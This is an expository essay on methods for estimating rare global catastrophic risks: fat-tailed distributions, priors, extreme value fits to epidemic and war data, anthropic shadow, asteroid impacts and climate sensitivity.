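# Methods for assessing fat-tailed and poorly quantified global catastrophic risks

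## Fat tails, missing data and the need for judgement

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does serious harm worldwide. The standard examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic, a large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and severe climate change, and lists now usually include threats from new technologies such as artificial intelligence. Most of these events are rare and some have never happened, so nobody can find their probability by counting past cases alone. The possible harm is so large that even a very small probability can matter a great deal. Researchers assess these risks with statistics of smaller disasters, physical models, scenarios, structured questioning of experts, forecasting, and models that break a catastrophe into steps. Each method relies partly on judgement, and much of the debate in the field is about where that judgement enters and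 whether outsiders can see it.

There is no agreed threshold for how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition. The U.S. Code (2022) defines it as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, without specifying a number of deaths, and limits "existential risk" to the potential for human extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. It defines existential risk more broadly than the U.S. Code, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, which some people might survive. A stated "probability of global catastrophe" therefore means little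 unless the reader knows which threshold it uses.

Probability is also only half of what an assessor wants to know. The expected loss is the average over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a loss L that occurs only if some event E happens, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard relation

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E],

or, in words, the chance of the event times the average loss given that it happens. An event half as likely and twice as bad has the same expected loss. The formula is silent on what to count as loss, or how to value lives that would never begin. Those are ethical choices, and the assessor has to make them before any multiplying starts.

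### Thin and fat tails

A probability distribution gives the probability of each possible size of loss. Its tail covers the largest and least likely losses. Estimates of catastrophic risk depend almost entirely on how fast the probabilities shrink in the tail as losses grow.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, calls a tail fat when the distribution's moment generating function is infinite. This function adds up the probabilities of all possible losses, each multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the loss. With a thin tail, the probabilities fall fast enough to keep the sum finite, at least if the weights grow slowly. With a fat tail, the sum is infinite however slowly the weights grow, because the probability of an extreme loss approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. The bell-shaped normal distribution is thin-tailed,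 while the Pareto distribution, or power law, and the lognormal are fat-tailed by this criterion. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, uses "fat" only for tails that decline like a power law, which excludes the lognormal.

Two hypothetical hazards each cause a mean loss of 1 unit per year. Annual losses from the first follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a loss above x is e⁻ˣ. Annual losses from the second follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 and a minimum loss of 1/3, so the chance of a loss above x is (1/(3x))^1.5 for x ≥ 1/3.

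| Annual loss above | Chance, exponential | Share of expected loss, exponential | Chance, Pareto | Share of expected loss, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 20% | 3.7% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.05% | 0.61% | 18% |
| 100 | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ | about 4 in 10⁴² | 0.019% | 5.8% |

In an ordinary bad year, with a loss somewhat above 3, the exponential hazard looks slightly more dangerous than the Pareto hazard. A loss above 100 is practically impossible under the exponential distribution, but has a chance of about 1 in 5,200 each year under the Pareto. Pareto losses above 100 average 300, and 0.019% times 300 gives the 5.8% of expected loss in the last column. An analyst who ignored losses above 100 would therefore omit almost nothing from the exponential hazard's expected loss, but 5.8% of the Pareto hazard's. Weitzman objected to conventional cost-benefit studies of climate change partly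 because they make cuts of this sort. His later article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), compares how fast probabilities fall in the tail with how fast damages rise. In the Pareto example, probabilities fall fast enough to keep the mean finite, but the contribution of larger losses to that mean shrinks slowly.

Fat tails also make the historical record a poor guide. A thousand years of data on the Pareto hazard would have an 82% chance of containing no loss above 100, and the average computed from such a record would usually be too low. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) notes that under the power law behind the popular "80/20" rule, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. Fat-tailed quantities also tend to break records by wider margins, which Conte and Kelly illustrate with two measurements of hurricanes. The lowest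 central pressure ever recorded, Patricia's in 2015, beat the previous record by 1.1%, a small margin typical of a thin-tailed quantity. The gaps in damage are larger. Katrina tops the list since 1980 by 10%, and the storm in second place did 44% more damage than the third.

One objection to using fat-tailed distributions is that real losses are bounded. A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, and any distribution with a maximum is thin-tailed by Weitzman's criterion. Conte and Kelly accept this, but reply that a distribution with a high enough upper bound can be arbitrarily close to a fat-tailed one. In practice, whether a distribution is formally fat-tailed matters less than whether its probabilities are still falling slowly at losses large enough to count as a catastrophe.

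### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

The two hazards above came with their distributions attached. Real ones do not, and it helps to separate the kinds of uncertainty that result.

Some of the uncertainty is chance variation, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. Someone who knew the Pareto distribution exactly would still not know whether next year's loss will be 0.5 or 50. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the distribution itself. Suppose past data have settled the distribution for losses up to 3, but beyond that point the exponent might be 2.5 instead of 1.5. The chance of a loss above 3 is 3.7% either way, but the chance of a loss above 100 is about 33 times smaller with the higher exponent. A century of records would contain only about four losses above 3, too few to tell the two exponents apart confidently.

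Probability distributions are the natural tool for describing chance variation. When ignorance dominates, however, a precise distribution can create a misleading impression of objectivity, according to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), because readers mistake the number's precision for accuracy. Simply averaging over the distributions one thinks possible does not help, because uncertainty about a distribution's parameters itself fattens the tail, as Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

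Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places catastrophic AI risk in this category because specialists dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues write that analysts have not thought of many of the possible harms. An outcome missing from the list gets a probability of zero by default, and no calculation on the listed outcomes will reveal the error.

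### What a probability means when nothing has happened

Frequentists define an event's probability as its long-run frequency, which they estimate from repeated observations. This works for hurricanes, but an event with no past cases has an observed frequency of zero, which is compatible with a wide range of true probabilities. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 per year. A century of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no strike, and an analyst who relied only on that count would conclude that the risk was zero. The absence of a past event that wiped out humanity is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to record such an event if it had occurred. This effect is called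 the "anthropic shadow".

The alternative is the Bayesian account, in which a subjective probability measures how strongly a person or group believes that something will happen, given their evidence. They start from a prior, the probability they assigned before considering the evidence at hand, and revise it by Bayes' rule.

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach different risk estimates because they started with different priors. Suppose a catastrophe has not happened in 80 years, and its annual probability is either 1% or 0.1%. The chance of 80 years without it is 45% under the higher figure and 92% under the lower one, so the evidence favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Someone who began with equal credence in the two figures would now give the higher one 33% credence and put next year's risk at about 0.4%. Someone who began 90% sure of the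 higher figure would still give it 81% credence and put next year's risk at about 0.8%.

In most sciences, more data would soon outweigh differences between priors. Beard and colleagues note that data on existential hazards are too sparse for this, so the prior matters disproportionately. Weitzman had reached the same conclusion about extreme warming, arguing that outside the range of experience one has to rely on the prior more than one would like, and that the prior is largely subjective.

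A subjective probability is not arbitrary, because anyone who states one owes others the reasons for it, and they can attack those reasons or bring new evidence. In practice, people may not give their reasons. The best-known subjective probability in this field is probably "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, so two people's figures may refer to different outcomes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an extinction probability is informative only if it comes with a clear time horizon, a definition of the endpoint, the evidence behind it and the assumptions about how people will deploy the technology.

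### Which methods exist, and how good they are

Beard and colleagues made the broadest survey of how people have estimated the probability of global catastrophes in practice. They collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, then rated ten methods on a four-point scale for rigour, uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports what assessors do not know. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply the method, and usefulness covers both its credibility and its value for policy.

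| Method | What assessors do | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general premises, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project from smaller past events, or multiply a short chain of probabilities | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Work backwards from a failure through "and" and "or" branches | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
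| Bayesian networks | Link causes by conditional probabilities and update them on new evidence | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Apply existing climate, epidemic or asteroid models to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | State one person's probability | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many people's probabilities or take the median | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
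| Weighted aggregation | Give some people's answers more weight, for instance for past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation | Train experts, or have them exchange reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are themselves informal judgements, so the gap between "low" and "low/medium" means little. The broad pattern, that no method does well on everything, is still plausible. In practice, people mostly used the easy methods. 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

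The doomsday argument shows why the analytical methods perform so badly. It starts from the idea that the people born so far are more likely to make up at least 5% of all humans who will ever live than to be among the very first. Depending on the version and its assumptions, estimates range from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will do so within the next century. Beard and colleagues would use such arguments only as a source of priors.

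A model that uses real data can do just as badly. Two groups of researchers used the same toy model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that biosecurity then fails. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. The model's structure was clear, but the groups interpreted the same history differently when choosing its inputs.

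Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had earlier compared seven methods in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, believing that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method. Some of their candidates overlap with the later list. Evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities deserves more attention than it has had. In this method, the assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and the two need not add up to 100%. In their illustration, human adaptability might support survival over the next 1,000 years at 30% and extinction at 10%. The other 60% is assigned to neither outcome, so the answer shows how much the assessor does not know.

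Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods and having a panel of experts study all the results before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues thought that this would blend quite different perspectives and lose insight. They have a point, because a panel that turned the two influenza estimates into one figure would hide how far apart they are, which is the most informative thing about them.

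Seth Baum replied to Beard, Rowe and Fox in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) and summarised the paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). He argued that the probability of a catastrophe is the probability that some event occurs, multiplied by the probability that its harm then passes the chosen threshold. Estimating the second probability requires a different kind of study, of how survivors would cope. An expert on the outbreak of nuclear war may know little about how harvests and governments would fare afterwards. Baum also observed that methods rated as producing good results tend to be hard to use. The table mostly supports this, though weighted aggregation is rated as both hard to use and poor in its results.

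His other argument is that assessors often do not need a numerical estimate. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. This seems right, but most protective measures have some downside, and some reduce one danger while raising another. Beard and colleagues thought quantification necessary for setting priorities and weighing such trade-offs.

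In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease but argued that the field could easily improve on both. One example, from their original review, is training in calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. They cite evidence that a few hours with free tools teaches most people to report their own uncertainty reliably. Few of the people who had published personal estimates of existential risk gave any sign of having done this training.

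## Estimating rare disasters from historical records

Historians have recorded hundreds of wars and epidemics, nearly all too small to count as global catastrophes. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to extrapolate from the largest events in a record to larger ones that nobody has seen. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies it to epidemics and gives the example of Dutch engineers, who needed it to build dykes high enough for the worst sea levels.

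### Fitting the tail

The analyst picks a threshold u and sets aside every loss below it. A very high threshold leaves too few events to fit, while a low one lets ordinary events determine the shape of the tail. Analysts often choose the threshold by plotting the average amount by which larger losses exceed each candidate. In a power-law tail, this average rises in a straight line as the threshold rises, so the analyst looks for the point where the plot becomes straight.

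The next step is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above u. It gives the chance that a loss X exceeds some size x, given that it exceeds u:

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess over the threshold. The shape ξ, also called the tail index, sets how slowly the probability falls as x grows. When ξ is 0, the distribution is exponential. When ξ is above 0, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, so the hypothetical Pareto hazard of the previous section, whose exponent is 1.5, has a ξ of about 0.67. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite. Analysts usually estimate σ and ξ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded losses most probable.

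To extrapolate, the analyst puts a very large x into the formula and multiplies the result by the share of recorded events that exceed u. Multiplying this product by the number of events per year gives a yearly rate.

A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan supports the use of this formula. It shows that, for a large class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller losses look like. However, the theorem doesn't show whether a particular threshold is high enough, and it doesn't help if future losses come from a different distribution.

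### Epidemics and wars

Cirillo and Taleb compiled data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which had killed about 133,500 people when they closed their list in April 2020. About a third of the epidemics exceeded their threshold of 200,000 deaths. They estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and σ at about 1.17 million deaths.

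In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. They used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had usable death tolls, and left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the record, so they let that rate change over time while holding the distribution of intensity fixed. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu of 1918–1920 had a mean recurrence time of 91 years when that flu struck, and 400 years at the rate of new epidemics seen in 2000–2019.

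*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, including civilians. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts only battle deaths. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as large as the Second World War.

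| Fit | Measure of size | Threshold | ξ | What it implies for extreme events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | Deaths | 200,000 | 1.62 | About 1 in 90 epidemics above the threshold kills over a billion people |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics | Share of humanity killed per year | 0.001 per thousand | 1.40 | A pandemic killing most of humanity recurs in under 12,000 years |
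| Cirillo and Taleb, wars | Deaths, scaled to today's population | 145,000 | 1.59 | About 1 in 440 conflicts above the threshold kills over half of humanity |
| Clauset, interstate wars | Battle deaths | 7,061 | About 1.9 | The median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years |

The two fractions come from putting the fitted values into the formula, with deaths capped at the world's population. The 12,000-year figure is from a conference abstract of the same title by Marani and colleagues (2021), and applies if a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, in Nautilus, reports Clauset's waiting time, with a 5% chance that the wait is under 400 years and a 95% chance that it is under 11,000. An estimate based on 95 wars should have about this much uncertainty.

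All four values of ξ are above 1, far into the fat-tailed range. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) at least partly explains why the sizes of wars have such a fat tail. It compares each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Deaths held steady in 44% of cases, partly because the data often spread a total evenly over several years. Otherwise, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. A few such rises in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. The paper's model reproduced the historical sizes of wars only when it included these jumps. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation.

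### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Sampling error alone makes the extrapolations imprecise. In Cirillo and Taleb's epidemic fit, the chance that an epidemic above the threshold kills more than a billion people is 1.1%. With σ held fixed, lowering ξ by one standard error cuts that chance to 0.2%, and raising ξ by the same amount increases it to 2.9%.

The choice of threshold also affects the estimate. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that the power-law exponent kept growing as he raised the threshold. Above 33,000 deaths it was 0.344, equivalent to a ξ of 2.9. In a true power law the exponent would level off, whereas a log-normal distribution produces this drift. He found that a log-normal fitted the whole record well, and that a power law did about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics.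 Marani and colleagues' estimates from their own data were more stable, changing little as they varied the threshold from half to 20 times the value they chose.

Corral's alternative is very different in theory, because a log-normal has a finite mean, but it changes rather little in practice. His fitted log-normal implies a chance of about 0.7% that an epidemic above 200,000 deaths kills more than a billion people, which is well inside the sampling error of the power-law estimate. The two curves differ mainly at death tolls larger than the human population.

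Gaps in historical records make large events look rarer than they were, even if they don't change the shape of the tail. Randomly missing records seem to matter little for the tail's shape. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly deleted up to 10% of the wars above their threshold, 100,000 times, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the trials. But real gaps are not random. Cirillo and Taleb's data include no wars among Native Americans before Europeans arrived. The Correlates of War data, which Clauset used, list no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm*.

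Correcting death tolls for population growth changes the apparent frequency of great disasters much more than it changes the shape parameter ξ. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate, which is equivalent to 2.7 billion today, and the toll of the Plague of Justinian becomes 2.2 billion. The correction therefore raises the number of plagues with over a billion deaths from zero to two. In the war data, it shortens the average gap between conflicts with at least 5 million deaths from 93 years to 35, while ξ barely changes.

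Clauset objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that more people in Canada would mean more violence in a war in Yemen. This is a good argument about wars, but it is weaker for a pandemic that spreads everywhere, because such a pandemic can kill more people when there are more people to infect.

The last choice concerns the cap that the size of humanity puts on deaths, which rules out an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform each death toll y before fitting, using

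z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world population. Ordinary tolls hardly change, but z goes to infinity as y approaches H. They fit the tail to z and then convert back, which gives a finite mean. For epidemics above the threshold it is 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million for the simple average of the recorded cases. For wars above the 145,000 threshold it is 36.9 million against 17.7 million.

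Raising the cap in the war calculation from 7.2 to 9 billion people increases the mean only to 40.4 million, so the mean depends much more on having a cap than on its exact value. The transformation is still an assumption. There are no data anywhere near H, and another way of bending the tail there could give a different mean.

### When the process changes

These extrapolations all assume that large events will keep arising much as they did before. Researchers have long disputed whether this assumption holds for war, because no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War in size.

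Clauset tested whether this "long peace" could be luck. He counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths and found ten that began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. He estimated that the pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it became statistically convincing evidence of a change. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's Preventing Next World War*, he attributed any apparent decline to luck that could run out at any time.

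Failing to detect a change is weak evidence that there was none, especially when the test needs another century of data. A book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) calls Braumoeller's case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused". Spagat and colleagues also fault the Correlates of War list of interstate wars for leaving out the Napoleonic Wars and many colonial wars, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and so hides a later decline. Using a different dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that the rate of new wars fell sharply after 1950, and the evidence remained strong when they looked only at the larger wars.

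They make a good case that wars have become less frequent. That would lower the yearly chance of an enormous war, but it would not show that a war, once begun, is less likely to become enormous.

Nuclear weapons make the record even harder to use. These datasets include only two nuclear attacks, the ones that ended the Second World War, and the escalation data for 1946–2008 include none. Deterrence may have made wars between great powers rarer while making the worst possible war much worse, and a single value of ξ fitted to two centuries of wars cannot represent both effects. Cirillo and Taleb add that a modern war could reach everybody, whereas an ancient war in Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia.

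Vaccines can now cut short outbreaks that would once have run their course, but Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases have been emerging more often, partly because of environmental change. They estimate that tripling the present rate of emergence would shorten the recurrence time of a pandemic like the Spanish flu from 400 years to 127. This calculation assumes that new epidemics would resemble the old ones, which is unjustified for engineered pathogens. The epidemics in their data all ended before genetic engineering existed, so the fit contains no information about how often someone might release such a pathogen or how many people it might kill. Estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war therefore rely heavily on forecasters' judgement.

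### Extinctions that nobody could have recorded

The anthropic shadow is a possible bias that better record-keeping could not remove. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of any catastrophe that tends to destroy observers.

Suppose 100 planets each have a 50% chance of suffering a catastrophe that kills all potential observers nine times out of ten. About 50 planets escape it, 45 lose all their observers, and 5 suffer it but keep some. Observers then exist on 55 planets, and only 9% of those have the catastrophe in their past, although the true rate is 50%.

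In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) denies that this selection effect biases estimates from the historical record in the way that survivorship bias would. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that observers who reason correctly reach the same conclusions as if they had ignored the selection effect, though its author professes to be extremely uncertain.

For example, suppose observers on one of the planets find no catastrophe in their past and want to know whether the chance of one was 50% or 10%. If they ignore selection, a record without a catastrophe is 1.8 times as likely under the lower chance (90% against 50%). If they consider only planets with observers, the ratio falls to 1.09 (99% against 91%). But their survival is also evidence, since it is 1.65 times as likely under the lower chance (91% against 55%). Multiplying the last two ratios gives 1.8 again.

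The anthropic shadow disappears if observers may count their own existence as evidence, but if they must take it for granted, they can learn almost nothing from a clean record. The first view seems stronger, because survival does depend on the rate they are trying to estimate, but how to reason from one's own existence is still contested. The dispute matters most for events that would kill everyone or nearly everyone, and makes little difference to estimates for wars and epidemics that leave most people alive.

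### Why asteroids are easier

Asteroid impacts are among the hazards that Ćirković and colleagues had in mind, but they are much easier to assess than wars or epidemics. Astronomers can count the asteroids that pass near Earth and calculate their orbits decades ahead, without waiting for collisions. Surveys have found the great majority of those wider than 1 km, and none of the known ones is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Craters on the Moon provide a separate record that doesn't depend on what happened to life on Earth. On average, an asteroid wider than 1 km hits Earth roughly once in several hundred thousand years.

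Researchers can then calculate the energy of an impact from the asteroid's mass and speed. A rocky asteroid 1 km wide, arriving at 20 km per second, would release roughly as much energy as 75,000 million tonnes of TNT, and one twice as wide would release eight times as much. The count of asteroids also stays usable for a long time, because their population changes very slowly and does not depend on technology or politics. Estimating how many people would die is harder, because the death toll depends on how much sunlight the dust and soot would block, how far harvests would fall and how well the survivors would share the remaining food.

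## How the upper tail of climate sensitivity is estimated

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in global mean temperature from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It cannot be measured directly because the Earth takes centuries to settle after such a change. Physics fixes sensitivity at roughly one value, so the long upper tail in published estimates comes from ignorance of that value rather than from chance variation.

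### Why the distribution is skewed

If nothing else changed, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Snow and ice melt and expose darker surfaces, and clouds change too. Suppose that each degree of warming sets off changes that add g degrees more. The final warming S is then the original 1.2 °C plus g times S, which rearranges to

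S = 1.2/(1 − g).

The total feedback g is the sum of the separate feedbacks. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses one set of climate models in which water vapour (combined with changes in how temperature falls with height) contributes 0.42, clouds 0.17, and snow and ice 0.11, for a total of 0.70. The models disagree most about clouds, which account for more than 60% of the variance in the total.

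Equal errors in g do not produce equal errors in S. At a g of 0.65, sensitivity is 3.4 °C. Lowering g by 0.1 reduces it to 2.7 °C, while raising g by 0.1 increases it to 4.8 °C, and raising it by another 0.1 gives 8 °C. A symmetric distribution for g therefore becomes a distribution for S with a long upper tail. Roe and Baker derive its density as

h(S) = (1.2/S²) × f(1 − 1.2/S),

where f is the density of g. At very large S, the value 1 − 1.2/S is close to 1 and f hardly changes any more, so the chance of exceeding S falls only in proportion to 1/S. That is a power law with a tail index ξ of 1, and its mean is infinite. It arises only if f gives some probability to values of g around 1, where the formula implies runaway warming. Roe and Baker call such values unphysical.

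The table shows the formula's results when g is normally distributed with a mean of 0.65. Roe and Baker use a standard deviation of 0.13 as typical of climate models. The last column includes the small probability that g is 1 or more.

| Standard deviation of g | 5th percentile of S | 95th percentile of S | Chance of 4.5–8 °C | Chance above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.8 °C | 57 °C | 18% | 16% |
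| 0.13 | 2.1 °C | 8.8 °C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.3 °C | 6.5 °C | 18% | 2.3% |
| 0.065 | 2.6 °C | 4.9 °C | 10% | 0.1% |

Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding feedbacks would not narrow the range of sensitivity much. They pointed out that the chance of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C barely depends on the standard deviation, as the first three rows show. But that chance stays level because, as the standard deviation falls, probability moves into the interval from above 8 °C as fast as it leaves at the lower end. The chance of more than 8 °C falls sevenfold over the same three rows, and halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts the width of the 5–95% range by about two-thirds. These results favour the reply by Hannart and colleagues (2009), who argued that, on Roe and Baker's own assumptions, a smaller spread in feedbacks reduces the uncertainty in sensitivity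 almost proportionally.

The formula also assumes that g stays the same as the planet warms. Roe and Baker made a preliminary check of two known departures from this assumption, one involving water vapour and the other the heat that a warmer surface radiates. Together these were equivalent to lowering g by only 0.01 to 0.02, and removing the skew would take changes about 25 times as large. Other interactions could be stronger, but they are much harder to identify.

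### Weitzman's tail arithmetic

To estimate rough probabilities for extreme warming, Weitzman started from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity and a "likely" range of 2 to 4.5 °C, where "likely" means a probability above 66%. It did not exclude values well above 4.5 °C.

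The report drew on 22 studies of sensitivity. From each, Weitzman took the value that sensitivity had only an estimated 5% chance of exceeding. These values averaged 7 °C, with a median of 6.4 °C, so he set the chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C at 5%. He then looked at the shapes of the upper tails and set the chance of one above 10 °C at about 1%.

Sensitivity in this narrow sense leaves out the carbon dioxide and methane that warming itself would release from permafrost, wetlands and other soils. Torn and Harte estimated from 420,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that such releases add about 0.067 to g. This addition would raise 3 °C of warming to only 3.6 °C, but it would raise 7 °C to 11.5 °C (g rises from 0.828 to 0.895) and 10 °C to 22.6 °C (g rises from 0.88 to 0.947). Weitzman rounded the results down to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, about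 two centuries after the doubling became unavoidable.

He was open about how much of this was judgement. He gave all 22 studies equal credibility, although he knew that some might be less reliable than others. Where the IPCC's table and graphs disagreed about a study, he had to choose between them. The table gave no upper limit for one study, so he used 8.2 °C from the graphs. This biased his average downwards, because the graphs cut off every distribution at 10 °C. He also assumed that actual warming after 200 years would have roughly the same distribution as sensitivity. He called the final probabilities "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and used them only to illustrate a theorem about expected loss that did not depend on the exact numbers.

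The result is fragile, since it would fall from 22.6 °C to 13.9 °C if the extra feedback were half as large. Averaging the studies' upper limits is a more basic problem, because many of the studies used different evidence and the true sensitivity has to be compatible with all of it. The average gives a tail about as long as that of a typical single study, as if the other 21 had added no information. Weitzman acknowledged that he had not tried to combine the studies formally.

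### How the prior shapes the tail

Each study's tail also depends on its prior. Many researchers used a uniform prior, which makes every sensitivity up to some maximum, usually 10 °C, equally probable before they consider the evidence. Some defended this choice as a neutral expression of ignorance.

Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, see no principled basis for a uniform prior on climate sensitivity, S. One could equally describe the climate by λ, the extra energy that the Earth sends to space for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre. S is about 3.7/λ, so either quantity determines the other. Annan and Hargreaves compare a uniform prior on S with a uniform prior on λ, each running from 0.37 to 10. The two priors imply strong and incompatible beliefs about sensitivity, so neither represents ignorance.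 Before any data are considered, the prior that is uniform in S gives a 57% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C. The prior that is uniform in λ gives a 5% chance of that outcome and a 65% chance that sensitivity is below 1 °C.

Annan and Hargreaves then updated three priors with the same evidence. The third prior, a half-Cauchy distribution, has a long tail and gives a 50% chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C. The table shows the resulting 5–95% ranges.

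| Evidence | Uniform in S | Half-Cauchy in S | Uniform in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling in the last ice age | 1.0–4.2 °C | 1.0–3.8 °C | 0.5–3.0 °C |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.2–6.3 °C | 1.1–5.0 °C | 1.0–3.1 °C |
| Year-to-year changes in heat balance | 1.2–6.9 °C | 1.2–5.2 °C | 1.1–3.2 °C |

With the evidence from historical warming, the choice of prior alone doubles the upper limit, from 3.1 to 6.3 °C, but moves the lower limit by only 0.2 °C. With the year-to-year evidence, the upper limit would keep rising without bound as the uniform prior's 10 °C maximum was raised.

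Some studies use a prior without stating it, because they treat a measurement and its margin of error as a probability distribution for the true value. Annan and Hargreaves show how this can go wrong with a man who drops a stone from head height while a colleague times the fall. The stopwatch reads 0.60 seconds, with a standard error of 0.25 seconds. Treating that error as a distribution for the true time gives a 16% chance that the man is less than 60 cm tall. Anybody who started from the known heights of adult men would learn almost nothing from the measurement. Researchers have no population of Earths from which to take a comparable prior for climate sensitivity.

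In *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), the climate scientist Judith Curry took a more radical view, replying to an earlier paper by Annan and Hargreaves. They had argued that reasonable priors put the 95% upper limit close to 4 °C, while conceding that no prior can represent complete ignorance. Curry argued that too little was known about sensitivity to justify probabilities of this kind. She preferred methods that leave some belief unassigned, like the evidential reasoning that Tonn and Stiefel recommended for extinction risk. She also endorsed the argument that how often climate models produce a given result is weak evidence about the real climate, since all the models share known faults.

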